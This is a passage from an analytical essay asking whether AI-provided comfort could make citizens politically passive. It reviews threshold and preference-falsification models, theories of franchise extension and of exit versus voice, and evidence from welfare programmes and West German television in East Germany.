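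More generally, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed 12.2.

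In this model, comfort can raise thresholds slightly, since people with more to enjoy at home want to see more people protesting before they join. With a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, nearly everybody protests under Granovetter's equation. If free flats and good tutors raise the mean to 27, a small change in attitudes, fewer than four people in 100 protest.

By the same arithmetic, a small fall in comfort, or a few unusually stubborn newcomers, could bring nearly everyone back to protesting. Chance alone can also change turnout sharply. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, just over half of them will produce no rioters or only one, although a crowd whose own thresholds were spread exactly evenly would riot in full.

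Real crowds may be less sensitive to exactly who is present than Granovetter's model implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do reduces this sensitivity, since someone may act before her threshold is reached and so fill a gap between other people's thresholds. The model also takes people's preferences as given and assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing, but citizens who deal mostly with AI systems at home might see very little of each other's discontent.

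### Quiet that hides what people want

Thresholds explain why people who want change may stay at home. They may also say in public that they don't want it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) he used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against him from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it could win. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

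In Kuran's model, people deciding whether to support the government or the opposition in public ignore their own tiny influence on the outcome. They weigh the social rewards of each choice against the discomfort of hiding what they think. The rewards for joining a side grow with its size and include camaraderie, social support and a sense of importance, none of which has to come from the police. Most members of the comfortable country's parliament might privately think that humans should write the budget, yet each might call the idea cranky in public because everyone else seems to.

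Such a society can change suddenly. Suppose nobody publicly supports the opposition, but everybody would if they believed that more than 20 percent already did. Kuran calculates the "revolutionary potential" of a situation by taking the size of the shift that would occur, subtracting the push needed to start it, and dividing by the largest possible shift. Here the potential is (1 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.8, even though the society looks calm. If the tipping point were 50 percent and the shift would stop at 80 percent, the potential would be 0.3.

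The potential for revolution can also be zero. If too few people privately want change, or the rewards for dissent are too small, the only stable outcome is the one that already exists, and even startling news about other people's opinions could not start a revolution. This is closer to what soft lock-in requires, but the potential would also have to stay at zero, and shifts in private opinions or social rewards can still create a tipping point that was not there before.

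Kuran's 1989 model takes private opinions as fixed. In his later work, as the website Living Economics summarises it, views that people treat as unthinkable can eventually become "unthought". Someone who has never heard an argument against a caste system, for example, may not come up with one. Preference falsification would then at first hide dissent that could lead to revolt, but eventually remove it, because the children of silent dissenters would never learn what their parents really believed. That would make quiet less likely ever to end.

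Elites might also try to shape private opinion directly. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models what happens when AI makes mass persuasion cheaper. A single elite that needs majority approval has reason to keep the public divided, so that it can win a majority for whatever it later wants. When two elites compete, each may instead try to build agreement that the next rival would struggle to overturn. Only the second result resembles a calm society, and it comes from competition for power rather than from comfort.

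*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* tests Kuran's idea in a computer simulation. It reproduces the pattern he described, in which political cascades are rare but sweeping, and examines how much the outcome depends on what citizens know about the rest of the system. Real uprisings fit his model less neatly. In the model, the people who most dislike the government act first, but moderate liberals and conservatives began the Egyptian protests of 2011, and the Muslim Brotherhood joined late.

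### Why rulers might share power instead of paying

None of these models explains who pays for the comfort, or why. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson start from that question in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Between 1832 and 1884, Britain's elite gave the vote to large numbers of poorer men, who could be expected to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson ask why the elite didn't instead keep power and pay the poor to stay quiet.

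They argue that the poor would not have believed the offer. The poor can threaten revolution only in some years, for instance when they are well organised or the economy has collapsed. The elite will pay in those years, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the payments last, because the poor majority then sets the taxes.

In an invented example, a poor person earns 10 a year, and the highest workable tax on the rich would bring her another 8. Democracy would give her 18 a year. A revolution would give her 15 a year, because the fighting would destroy part of the economy. Each year there is a chance *q* that the poor can revolt, and the elite pay her the extra 8 only in years when the poor can. If she values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, then in a year when the poor can revolt, the elite's promise is worth the equivalent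 of 10.8 + 7.2*q* a year to her.

With *q* = 0.1 the promise is worth 11.5, so she would rather revolt, and the elite have to give her the vote. With *q* = 0.8 it is worth 16.6, and payments are enough. The break-even point is about 0.58. (When *q* is only somewhat lower than this, she might accept payment now because she expects to get the vote next time, so the elite could delay.)

The people who threaten unrest most often may therefore be the ones who don't get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe and the strongest labour movement. Bismarck's government introduced a welfare state but kept real power away from parliament, while Britain and France, whose workers were less organised, extended the franchise. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed land in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when communism threatened both, and stayed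 undemocratic for decades. Redistribution may have delayed democracy there, but both countries democratised from the late 1980s.

Elites may instead have extended the vote because their values had changed, parties wanted new voters, or the middle class wanted allies. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before elites in Germany and Sweden gave way. Disraeli's Conservatives extended the vote in 1867 mostly in the towns, where they were weak, and lost the next election. When Earl Grey introduced reform in 1831, he told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The riots before each reform support Acemoglu and Robinson's account better than his speech does, because a politician trying to win over nervous landowners had reason to say this whatever his motives.

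The model makes soft lock-in hard to explain when nobody can threaten the elite, because the elite then pay nothing. A population that had permanently lost its power to revolt should lose its comfort too, unless its rulers were generous for some other reason or provision cost them almost nothing. The leverage people might lose to AI would therefore help explain why they stay quiet, but make it harder to explain why they stay comfortable. Rulers may also prefer force, which would end the soft form of lock-in. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, adds the cost of repression to the elite's calculation, and *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model in which automation and repression reinforce each other.

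### When the unhappiest people leave

Hirschman's 1970 book describes how protest can weaken without any involvement from rulers. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to the roads, so competition eased the pressure on poor managers by removing the people who would have complained loudest.

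Granovetter's square shows how strong this effect could be. If the ten people with the lowest thresholds move abroad, the person with a threshold of 10 never sees ten others protest, so nobody protests, even though the remaining ninety are as unhappy as before. This assumes that the people most ready to protest are also the first to leave, which is plausible but not certain, since leaving takes money and somewhere to go.

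In a country full of AI services, people could stop relying on a public service without moving house. A parent who dislikes the local school's teaching might once have gone to the school board. With AI, she could instead give her child better lessons from a tutor in the evenings and solve the problem for her family within a week. As more parents did this, the school board would hear from fewer of them each year, and those who still came would have the least practice in arguing with officials. The others would stay away because they had found a quicker remedy than politics, not because they were apathetic or afraid.

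Easy exit can strengthen voice too. Gehlbach, who turned Hirschman's book into a game-theoretic model, assumes that exit hurts both the members who leave and the organisation they leave. Its leaders can prevent departures by choosing better policies, and members who have a say share the benefit of staying together. A credible threat to leave therefore gives people something to bargain with. But leaders may be better off suppressing voice. Whether they bargain or suppress depends partly on whether they lose anything when people go, and an AI provider that loses little when one family leaves has little reason to bargain.

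Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) describes how East Germans had mostly experienced leaving and protesting as alternatives, but in 1989 mass flight to West Germany and growing demonstrations together brought down the regime. Kuran's model suggests one reason the two worked together. When thousands of people leave at once, those who stay learn how many others were unhappy. They learn much less when people leave a few at a time, so gradual exit is the greater danger to protest.

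### Comfort might make people ask for more

So far *V*, the life a person thinks change could bring, has stayed fixed while her provision improves, but *V* may rise too. Tocqueville, whose soft despotism depends on people settling for comfort, also described the opposite tendency. In *Democracy in America* he wrote that people hate privileges more as privileges become fewer, because a small inequality stands out when everyone is nearly equal. In his 1856 book on the French Revolution he argued that a bad government is usually in most danger when it begins to reform. Later writers call this the Tocqueville effect, or rising expectations.

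The acceptance model gives a rough idea of how fast expectations would have to rise. If provision doubles and *L* stays fixed, *V* has to grow about tenfold before the person is as ready to seek change as she was, again assuming *p* = 0.3 and logarithmic utility. If *L* rises in step with *V*, both only need to double. People who judge their lives by what their society could now provide might well expect that much.

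The political scientist James Davies argued that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal, because people have come to expect that things will keep getting better. This agrees with the evidence on income shocks and civil war. If he is right, an AI-governed society would be most vulnerable to revolution after services failed, for example after a month without working clinics, and might stay quiet as long as services kept improving.

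However, frustration alone is a poor predictor of revolt. Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Frustrated people still have to believe that others will join them. Rising expectations can create the discontent for a revolt but not the organisation, which a long calm may have eroded.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued, more optimistically, that people who grow up with economic security take it for granted and come to care more about freedom, self-expression and having a say. He called these priorities post-materialist. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Christian Welzel used surveys from about eighty societies to argue that these values spread with prosperity and that people who hold them demand democracy. They also pointed out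 that petitions, boycotts and demonstrations had become more common in rich countries while turnout and party membership fell. If they are right, comfort changes the form of political action more than it reduces the amount, and observers who count only votes will mistake that change for a decline.

The measurements are open to criticism. Inglehart's short questionnaire asked people to choose among national goals such as keeping order, fighting rising prices, protecting free speech and giving people more say. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt showed in 1991 that the questionnaire misleads when unemployment is the main worry, because it included no goal about jobs. People who stopped worrying about prices and started worrying about work could therefore look post-materialist. Inglehart and Welzel's broader index of self-expression values includes whether people have signed a petition, so it partly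 measures the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. Axel Hadenius and Jan Teorell (2005) found little evidence that these values predict later democracy after accounting for how democratic a country already was. Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen reached a similar result in 2017, and living in a democracy may itself teach people such values. Acemoglu and Robinson, with Simon Johnson and Pierre Yared, showed in 2008 that although rich countries are more democratic on average, a country that grows richer does not reliably become more democratic. These results weaken the claim that prosperity leads to democracy, but they do not support the claim that prosperity makes people passive, because a country's institutions can stay the same while its citizens protest more.

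### Quiet from powerlessness

People may also be quiet because they have learned that speaking up gets them nowhere. In the acceptance model, this means a low *p*. Someone who could win 1,000 but sees only a 5 percent chance of success, with a fallback of 10, will settle for about 13. She does not try even though she has almost nothing to lose, so an observer who took her silence for comfort would be wrong.

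In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three ways in which power works. The powerful can win an open dispute, keep an issue off the agenda so that no dispute takes place, or influence what people want so that they never form a grievance. In that last case even an honest opinion poll would find nothing. The difficulty is showing that people would have wanted something else. Without such evidence, a critic can dismiss any satisfied person as manipulated, much as Marcuse could. (Whether contentment of this kind should count in a society's favour is a separate question, about adaptive preferences.)

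John Gaventa looked for that evidence in the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), he asked why the valley's poor residents had so seldom challenged a British-owned company that controlled most of the land and took great wealth out of the valley. Over almost a century of the valley's history, he compared periods when the company's hold was strong with periods when it weakened. Resistance tended to appear when the hold weakened, which is hard to explain if people were content or their culture simply favoured acceptance.

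He also described how people who lost a strike or a dispute over land became less likely to try again. Because they stopped trying, they had fewer chances to learn how to organise or to discover that their neighbours had the same complaints, and the company needed less and less effort to keep its position. This loop resembles Tocqueville's, but it starts with defeat rather than comfort. The early defeats in the valley often involved open force, so the valley's history does not show that such a loop can begin without force.

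Evidence from one valley is limited, but Gaventa's method could help separate the explanations. A test would give people a better chance of success without changing what they receive, for example by letting a citizens' assembly overrule the AI systems on housing. If complaints then increase, the earlier quiet came at least partly from powerlessness. If few people use the assembly even when they know it works, comfort becomes a better explanation, but they may still be leaving the effort to others.

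## Do welfare payments make people politically quiet?

Gaventa's method is to look at what happens when people's chances of success change. Welfare programmes change what people receive but mostly leave votes, unions and courts as they were, so their effects are close to a test of whether provision alone makes people politically quiet. Some of the politicians who built the first programmes expected it to.

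### Bismarck's insurance and the socialist vote

Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the German Empire, first tried to suppress the socialist party, whose share of the vote had risen from 3.2 percent in 1871 to 9.1 percent in 1877. In 1878, after two attempts on the emperor's life, his government outlawed most socialist activity, and within a year it had banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications. Socialists could still run for parliament as individuals.

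When this failed, Bismarck added insurance. A law of 1883 gave industrial workers a doctor, medicine and up to thirteen weeks of sick pay of at least half the local wage. Accident insurance followed in 1884 and pensions in 1889. Bismarck had other reasons, such as gaps in the liability laws and the failings of the old poor relief, but he was open about wanting to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". He predicted that workers with care in sickness and old age would stop listening to the socialists.

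Kersting (2025) tested that prediction in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*. About 35 percent of blue-collar workers already had health insurance through a firm, a craft or a miners' guild, so the law newly insured many more workers in some places than in others. Kersting followed Prussian constituencies through seven elections between 1874 and 1890, allowing for the number of blue-collar workers in each. The socialists gained more where the law insured more new people. A difference of one standard deviation in newly insured workers corresponds to about 80 percent of the party's average gain between the last election before the law and the first after it. Bismarck's coalition tended to lose votes, and in 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party.

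The first of these gains came before anyone had seen a doctor under the scheme, which started after the 1884 election. Kersting argues that the party gained because voters credited it for social reform, which it had long demanded, and that it kept this credit by becoming more reformist itself. Bismarck made this easier by admitting in parliament that even the modest progress so far would not exist without social democracy and the fear of it, and socialist candidates quoted him in their campaigns.

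Kersting's method compares constituencies, so it can't detect an effect that reached all of them equally, such as every German worker becoming slightly more loyal to the state. Historians who call the reform a success point to roughly this kind of effect, since the Social Democratic Party became less revolutionary over the following decades and supported the war in 1914. Those who call it a failure judge it by the party's election results. Both may be right, but neither group describes a population that had lost interest in politics.

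The insurance does seem to have reduced exit. Khoudour-Castéras (2008) argues in *Welfare State and Labor Mobility* that it played a key role in the rapid fall in German emigration before the First World War, because people considering a move to the United States compared benefits as well as wages. Exit fell while the socialist vote rose, as Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railways would suggest, but nobody has shown that the people who decided to stay were the ones voting socialist.

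### Why governments pay

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward extended the suspicion about Bismarck's motives into a general theory of American relief. They argued that the amount of relief depends much more on disorder than on need. In their account, the state expands relief when poor people riot and shrinks it once the turmoil subsides, which pushes people back into low-paid work.

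*The squeaky wheel gets the grease* (2022) tests a similar idea on 54 countries between 2002 and 2015. A larger share of the population tended to be receiving social assistance a year or two after riots. General strikes and anti-government demonstrations had no such relationship. The researchers suggest that governments aim assistance at the poor, who are more likely to riot than to join a general strike, and use pensions and unemployment insurance to contain formal workers. The link with riots was clearer in emerging economies than in the older rich ones. The data are rough, because the riot counts come mostly from *The New York Times* and the researchers filled gaps in the assistance figures by averaging the years on either side.

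Even a perfect correlation of this kind would only be evidence about why governments pay, not about whether the payments calm people. Payments meant to prevent riots can lead to more riots, and people can be calmed by payments that were made simply out of generosity. The motive also makes the effect harder to measure. If governments send money wherever unrest is worst, spending and unrest will be correlated even if every payment calms its recipient. Researchers therefore look for payments allocated for reasons unrelated to unrest, ideally by lottery.

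Piven and Cloward's theory is also hard to reconcile with permanent political quiet. If governments cut relief once unrest ends, the comfort doesn't last. This is why the poor majority in Acemoglu and Robinson's model distrusts the elite's promises.

### A thousand dollars a month

The cleanest test of money by itself was a randomised trial in the United States. A non-profit gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found no effect of the larger payments on political participation, political engagement, trust in government, polarisation or support for democracy.

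This result counts against two opposite theories. The first is that poor people vote less because they lack money and time, so cash should bring them into politics. Richer Americans do vote more, but the experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that gap would imply. The second is that comfort draws people out of politics, and the experiment found no sign of that. Recipients worked one or two hours a week less than the comparison group, and spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They did not spend it on politics, but they had spent little time on politics before.

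*Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, the organisation behind the study, reports that nearly all recipients told interviewers the money had not changed how politically active they were. People in both groups who avoided politics gave similar reasons, including anger at the country's divisions, disillusionment, and a lack of mental energy. One recipient had decided that "my personal peace" mattered more than anything going on outside. That is close to the attitude Tocqueville feared, but the cash does not seem to have caused it.

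Recipients did come to like their state's governor slightly more. The governors had nothing to do with the payments, so the researchers suspect that people in a better mood were kinder to whoever was in office. Because the payments were independent of government, recipients had no reason to feel grateful to the state or to fear losing the money if they criticised officials. This limits what the experiment can show about whether welfare pacifies people.

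State cash payments have raised turnout, at least in Brazil. Araújo studied the Renda Básica de Cidadania, which he describes as Latin America's largest unconditional cash transfer, and estimates that it raised turnout by three percentage points. Baumgartner, in *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, reports that more generous benefits also raised turnout under a Brazilian programme that paid families only if they met certain conditions. Voting is only one form of political voice, and it takes little effort. Still, neither study shows the drop in turnout we would expect if payments made people lose interest in politics.

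### Protests, riots and armed attacks

The best evidence that welfare reduces protest comes from Ethiopia. In 2005 the government launched a programme that eventually supported about eight million people. Most recipients did work such as terracing hillsides in return for food or cash worth about 15 percent of what their households consumed. Hirvonen, Machado and Simons (2024), in *Can social assistance reduce violent conflict and civil unrest?*, compared 247 districts that had the programme with 370 that did not, from 1997 to 2019. They estimate that the programme reduced the yearly chance of a protest or riot in a district by 2.6 percentage points, or 47 percent of the average in districts without it. They found no clear change in battles or attacks on civilians.

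Almost all of this effect comes from the years 2014 to 2018, when protests against the government spread through Oromia and Amhara, the country's two largest regions. In 2014, a district without the programme had about a 10 percent chance of a protest or riot, and the programme cut that by nearly six percentage points.

The government chose districts by how often they had needed emergency food aid, so the chosen districts may have differed from the rest in other ways. Researchers usually check for this by comparing earlier trends in the two groups, but protests before 2005 were so rare that this check proves little. The result is more credible because it held when Hirvonen and colleagues compared only similar districts, and because the effect was larger where more people were enrolled.

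Why protest fell is less certain. Recipients were not just too busy, since the effect was no stronger in the months when the public works took place, and the programme did not seem to work by protecting people from drought. Greater trust in the government may be a better explanation. In a household survey, recipients were by 2009 about nine percentage points more likely than other households to agree that the government does what is right for the people. They might have said so for fear of losing their benefits, because the local committees that chose recipients had close ties to the ruling party. The researchers reply that frightened people would also have praised the officials' competence, which recipients did not clearly do. This check is weak, because a cautious farmer may well sense which of the two questions is about loyalty. The survey also ended five years before the big protests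 started.

Even if the gratitude was real, Ethiopia was not a case of comfort without coercion. Freedom House, which rates political rights, classed it as not free from 2011, and security forces used tear gas and firearms against a crowd chanting at a festival in 2016. Despite the quieter districts, the prime minister resigned in 2018 and the ruling coalition dissolved the following year.

A much better experiment, in Niger, tested a different question, whether cash payments affect conflict. The government held public lotteries to choose villages for a programme that paid poor households about 11 percent of their consumption for two years. Premand and Rohner (2023), in *Cash and Conflict*, studied 3,891 villages, of which 1,190 took part. While the payments lasted, they raised the yearly risk of severe conflict in participating villages by 0.63 percentage points, roughly doubling a very small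 risk. Most of the increase came from foreign armed groups such as Boko Haram, which had reason to sabotage a popular government programme. The increase disappeared after the payments ended. The researchers also surveyed 3,500 households in an earlier part of the programme and found no difference in the number of disputes within or between villages.

The money did not bring peace to Niger, but this is weak evidence about whether comfortable people protest less. The villagers were mostly victims of the violence, and giving them more to eat would not make the outside militias attacking them more content.

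Broader comparisons of public spending mostly find that it reduces unrest. In *Do Government Transfers Reduce Conflict?*, Justino (2015) found that spending on social services reduced riots in India, using state-level data going back to 1960. In *Welfare Spending and Political Conflict*, a study of twelve Latin American countries from 1970 to 2010, Justino and Martorano (2017) found that welfare spending substantially reduced political conflict, especially where inequality was falling and trust in institutions was rising. Other kinds of spending had no such effect, and high military spending was associated with more conflict.

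Justino and Martorano recognised that conflict can affect welfare spending, just as spending can affect conflict. One of their solutions was to use welfare spending in neighbouring countries to predict a country's own, assuming that the neighbours' spending affects conflict at home only by influencing spending at home. That assumption is doubtful because the debt crisis and the end of the Cold War affected the whole region, and either could have changed both spending and conflict in several countries at once. Their other methods gave similar results, which is reassuring, though each has its own weaknesses. Much of the conflict they studied was also guerrilla war, terrorism and state violence, all of which can fall sharply in a country where people still protest often.

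### Voting for the government or leaving politics

Kosec and Mo (2025), in *The Unintended Consequences of Social Transfer Programs*, review quantitative research on how such payments affect politics and social life. Some programmes strengthened political engagement, trust in institutions and social cohesion, while others weakened them. In an article about the review, *Anti-poverty programs can change how people see the state and each other*, they say that it covers nearly 90 studies and that the most consistent result is higher support for whoever is in power.

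Greater support for an incumbent doesn't necessarily mean that people have withdrawn from politics. In a town of 1,000 adults, for example, 600 might vote, half of them for the governing party. If the party wins 60 percent after a new benefit arrives, 60 opponents could have changed their minds, with turnout still at 600. The same result could occur if 150 people who had never voted came out to thank the government, raising turnout to 750, or if 100 opponents no longer saw any point in voting, reducing it to 500. Only in the last case has the town become quieter, and vote shares without turnout figures can't distinguish it from the other two.

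The difference affects whether political quiet could be reversed. A voter who backs the government because it pays on time still follows politics enough to know who pays, and can vote against it when the money stops. Baumgartner reports a similar pattern in Brazil, where incumbents got little lasting reward for expanding benefits but seem to have lost votes when people lost theirs. Someone who stopped voting ten years ago may need a much stronger reason than a late payment to start again.

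Grateful voters can still make a government hard to replace. If one party wins every election for fifty years because it runs the clinics well, its rivals will struggle to find donors, candidates and people with experience of office, even if turnout is 80 percent. Attempts at change would then be less likely to succeed, although nobody had become apathetic. A study that ends after one or two elections would not detect this effect.

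How a programme is delivered seems to matter as much as how much it pays. According to Kosec and Mo, programmes that pay on time under clear rules tend to build trust in government, while delays and unclear selection can damage it. When people credit a charity or a foreign donor, the government may gain nothing, which fits the American experiment. People who are left out but think they are equally needy can become resentful. Programmes do more for participation when they teach civic skills or bring people into contact with public bodies, for instance by issuing identity cards.

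### Benefits that people organise to defend

Researchers who study policy feedback, or how a policy changes later politics, have found cases where benefits made people more politically active. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued that Social Security, the American public pension, turned older people into one of the country's most active political groups. It gave them income, free time and a benefit to defend. When politicians proposed cuts, pensioners wrote to Congress in large numbers. Poorer pensioners, who depended on the programme most, were especially active on this issue, although poor people usually participate less in politics.

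Suzanne Mettler found something similar among veterans of the Second World War, in *Soldiers to Citizens* (2005). The GI Bill paid for them to go to college or learn a trade, and those who used it went on to join more civic organisations and take part in more political activity than comparable veterans who did not. Mettler thought this was partly because the programme treated them fairly and respectfully. It is hard to be sure, because education tends to make people more active anyway, and the veterans who used the benefits may have been unusually public-spirited.

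Not every programme has this effect. In the 1990s, Joe Soss interviewed Americans who received one of two kinds of benefit. Mothers on the main cash programme for poor families dealt with caseworkers who had wide discretion over their lives. Many concluded that complaining was useless or risky, and they tended to think the same of government in general. People on disability insurance, which had more predictable rules, were less likely to reach these conclusions. The mothers' quiet looks like the powerlessness Gaventa found in the Clear Fork Valley, and generous payments would not necessarily have changed it. Being poor and dependent on the state does not always silence people, though. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* (2021) starts from evidence that Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer Americans, increased political participation.

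Pensioners who campaign against cuts complicate the idea of soft lock-in, because they are politically active but in defence of an arrangement they already have. If voice means trying to change an institution, a campaign to keep pensions exactly as they are hardly qualifies. People in the comfortable country might protest whenever someone threatened the clinics and still never ask who writes the budget. The programme's own supporters would then lock it in. Yet such campaigns also maintain the mailing lists, the organisers and the habit of confronting officials that people would need if they came to want something else. A society whose members campaign to defend their benefits is therefore in a better position to restart change than one where nobody has had to defend anything.

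Cuts can also lead people who never joined a pensioners' lobby to protest. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Austerity and Anarchy*, a study of budget cuts in Europe from 1919 to 2008, found that unrest tended to rise with the size of the cuts and that recessions alone did not explain the pattern. Justino and Martorano cite earlier work by Voth with the same result for eleven South American countries between 1937 and 1995. These findings fit the evidence that sudden losses of income are more dangerous than low income, and they make it unlikely that these populations had forgotten how to protest while they were receiving the money.

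Fear of riots may also lead a government to keep funding a welfare programme it would like to cut. Its citizens then have leverage that they rarely need to use. An outside observer would find it hard to tell them from citizens with no leverage, because both are quiet. The surest way to find out is to cut the benefits, but few governments would do that as an experiment.

### Small payments to people who still work

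All of these payments are much smaller than what people would receive under soft lock-in. In Ethiopia and Niger they covered only a small part of what households consumed, and most of the American recipients still needed a job even with $1,000 a month. They could still strike, change employers and refuse overtime, and their governments still depended on taxes from people like them, unlike a state funded by oil. Nobody has run an experiment in which people receive everything they need and their work no longer matters to anyone. If people become politically quiet only once they are very comfortable, these experiments would not detect the effect.

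Randomising individuals also cannot measure how payments affect a whole society. The American experiment compared people who lived in the same country, with the same parties, unions and newspapers. If payments caused unions to decline, recipients and non-recipients would lose them together, and the comparison would show no difference. The experiment also could not detect the tipping that Granovetter described, in which a slight rise in everyone's reluctance to protest keeps nearly all of them at home. The Ethiopian study comes closer because it compared whole districts, which probably helps explain why it found a larger effect on protest than studies that paid scattered individuals. But a district is still much smaller than a political system, and people in quiet districts could see others protesting nearby.

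Most of the studies are also too short to show the effects of permanent provision. For example, a three-year cash programme can't show whether a generation that grew up with provision would know how to organise. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* follows American families who received unconditional cash from casino profits. The parents' voting rate did not change. Children from the poorer families voted more often as adults, which is the opposite of what soft lock-in would predict. However, they had grown up around adults who still went to work, under a government that still needed those adults' taxes.

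## Does entertainment draw people away from politics?

Entertainment, unlike cash payments, is already abundant. Most people in rich countries have been able to watch television every evening since the 1960s, and many now have phones that can play more videos than they could watch in a lifetime. So if comfort makes people politically quiet by giving them something they would rather do, researchers should be able to detect the effect in existing societies.

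Entertainment might take up hours that people would otherwise spend on news, meetings and neighbours. It might also cheer them up enough that they think better of whoever governs them. The best-known evidence for the second effect comes from a dictatorship.

### West German television in East Germany

By the 1980s, between 85 and 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched West German television. Many scholars later credited these broadcasts with helping to bring down communism, because viewers could see how much richer the West was and hear news that their own state suppressed. But the signal did not reach most of the Dresden district, in the south-east, because of hills and distance.

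Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this gap in coverage to measure the effect of the broadcasts. They had survey answers from 3,564 people, mostly in their teens and twenties, collected by an East German youth research institute between November 1988 and February 1989. In the Dresden district, 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in seven other districts. Viewers and non-viewers held almost the same political opinions, but that comparison is misleading because people who disliked the regime may have watched more for that reason.

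Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared Dresden with the other districts and attributed the difference in opinion to the difference in viewing. They estimate that about 62 percent of respondents would watch West German television if they had reception but not if they lived in Dresden. If the average answer differed by 0.12 points between the regions, for example, the effect on each of these people would be 0.12 / 0.62, or about 0.19 points. East Germans moved to another county only about once in a lifetime, so few can have left Dresden for better reception.

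Western television made East Germans more supportive of the regime. The survey asked how much people agreed with three statements: they were convinced of Marxism-Leninism, they felt closely attached to East Germany, and the state exercised power in line with their views. Watching raised agreement by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, an increase Kern and Hainmueller put at 11 to 15 percent.

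They think the main reason was escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and access to the Western channels raised young people's satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Reports of Western crime and unemployment might also have put viewers off capitalism, but the evidence for this is weaker. If escapism explains the effect, its size may depend on how dull life was before. Someone who already has more films than she can watch would gain much less from another channel.

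Applications to leave the country fit the survey. They are a good measure of discontent because applicants risked losing their jobs and worse. From 1985 to 1988, counties in the Dresden district without Western television had 6.03 new applications a year per 1,000 residents, while those with at least partial reception had 2.82. However, the comparison covers only sixteen counties. East Berlin had Western television and still had 11.8 applications per 1,000 in 1988, second only to the Dresden district's 16.4, so many other things clearly influenced the decision to leave.

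The regime came to see the broadcasts as useful. After residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, local officials told the state that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate. In Marienberg, where a dish served 4,000 households, an order to remove it led to massive protests. In August 1988 the Politburo lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

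Dresden may have differed from other districts in ways that no one measured. Kern and Hainmueller found it similar in consumer spending, housing, pollution and how it had voted in 1946. They got the same result from a 1984 survey when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had poor reception. Fear may have affected the answers, although respondents filled in unmarked forms and put them in a sealed urn. Fear would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden were more or less afraid than people elsewhere.

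### The protests of 1989

The Berlin Wall fell nine months after the survey ended, so any support the television had added was not enough to save the regime. Television could still have kept some places quieter than others. If so, counties without reception should have protested more.

Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, found that access to West German television made no difference to the chance of a protest in East Germany. They used records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990 and accounted for more than twenty other differences between counties, as they explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, had found that television affected neither how fast protest spread nor whether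 college students joined in.

These results are as hard to reconcile with the theory that Western entertainment held the revolution back as with the theory that Western news spread it, although most people who discuss them use them against the news theory. The two effects may have cancelled out. Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes Less is More*, found that when East German state television misreported the emigration crisis in the weeks before the revolution, viewers who could check its claims against West German news disapproved. The West German channels that had entertained people for years may therefore have made them angrier once there was a crisis to report. Alternatively, a modest difference in attitudes may stop mattering once a cascade of the kind Kuran described has begun, because people then respond mainly to what their neighbours are doing.

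Personal contact seems to have had more effect than television. In 1972 East Germany made it easier for West Germans to visit family and friends, with especially simple procedures for districts near the border. Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, compared districts just inside this border zone with districts just outside it. The districts inside received 13.5 percent more visitors and had 25 percent more days of protest in 1989. In the free election of March 1990, the former ruling party's share of the vote was 9.6 percent lower there. All these districts already had West German television, so the visits must have had some effect beyond that of television.

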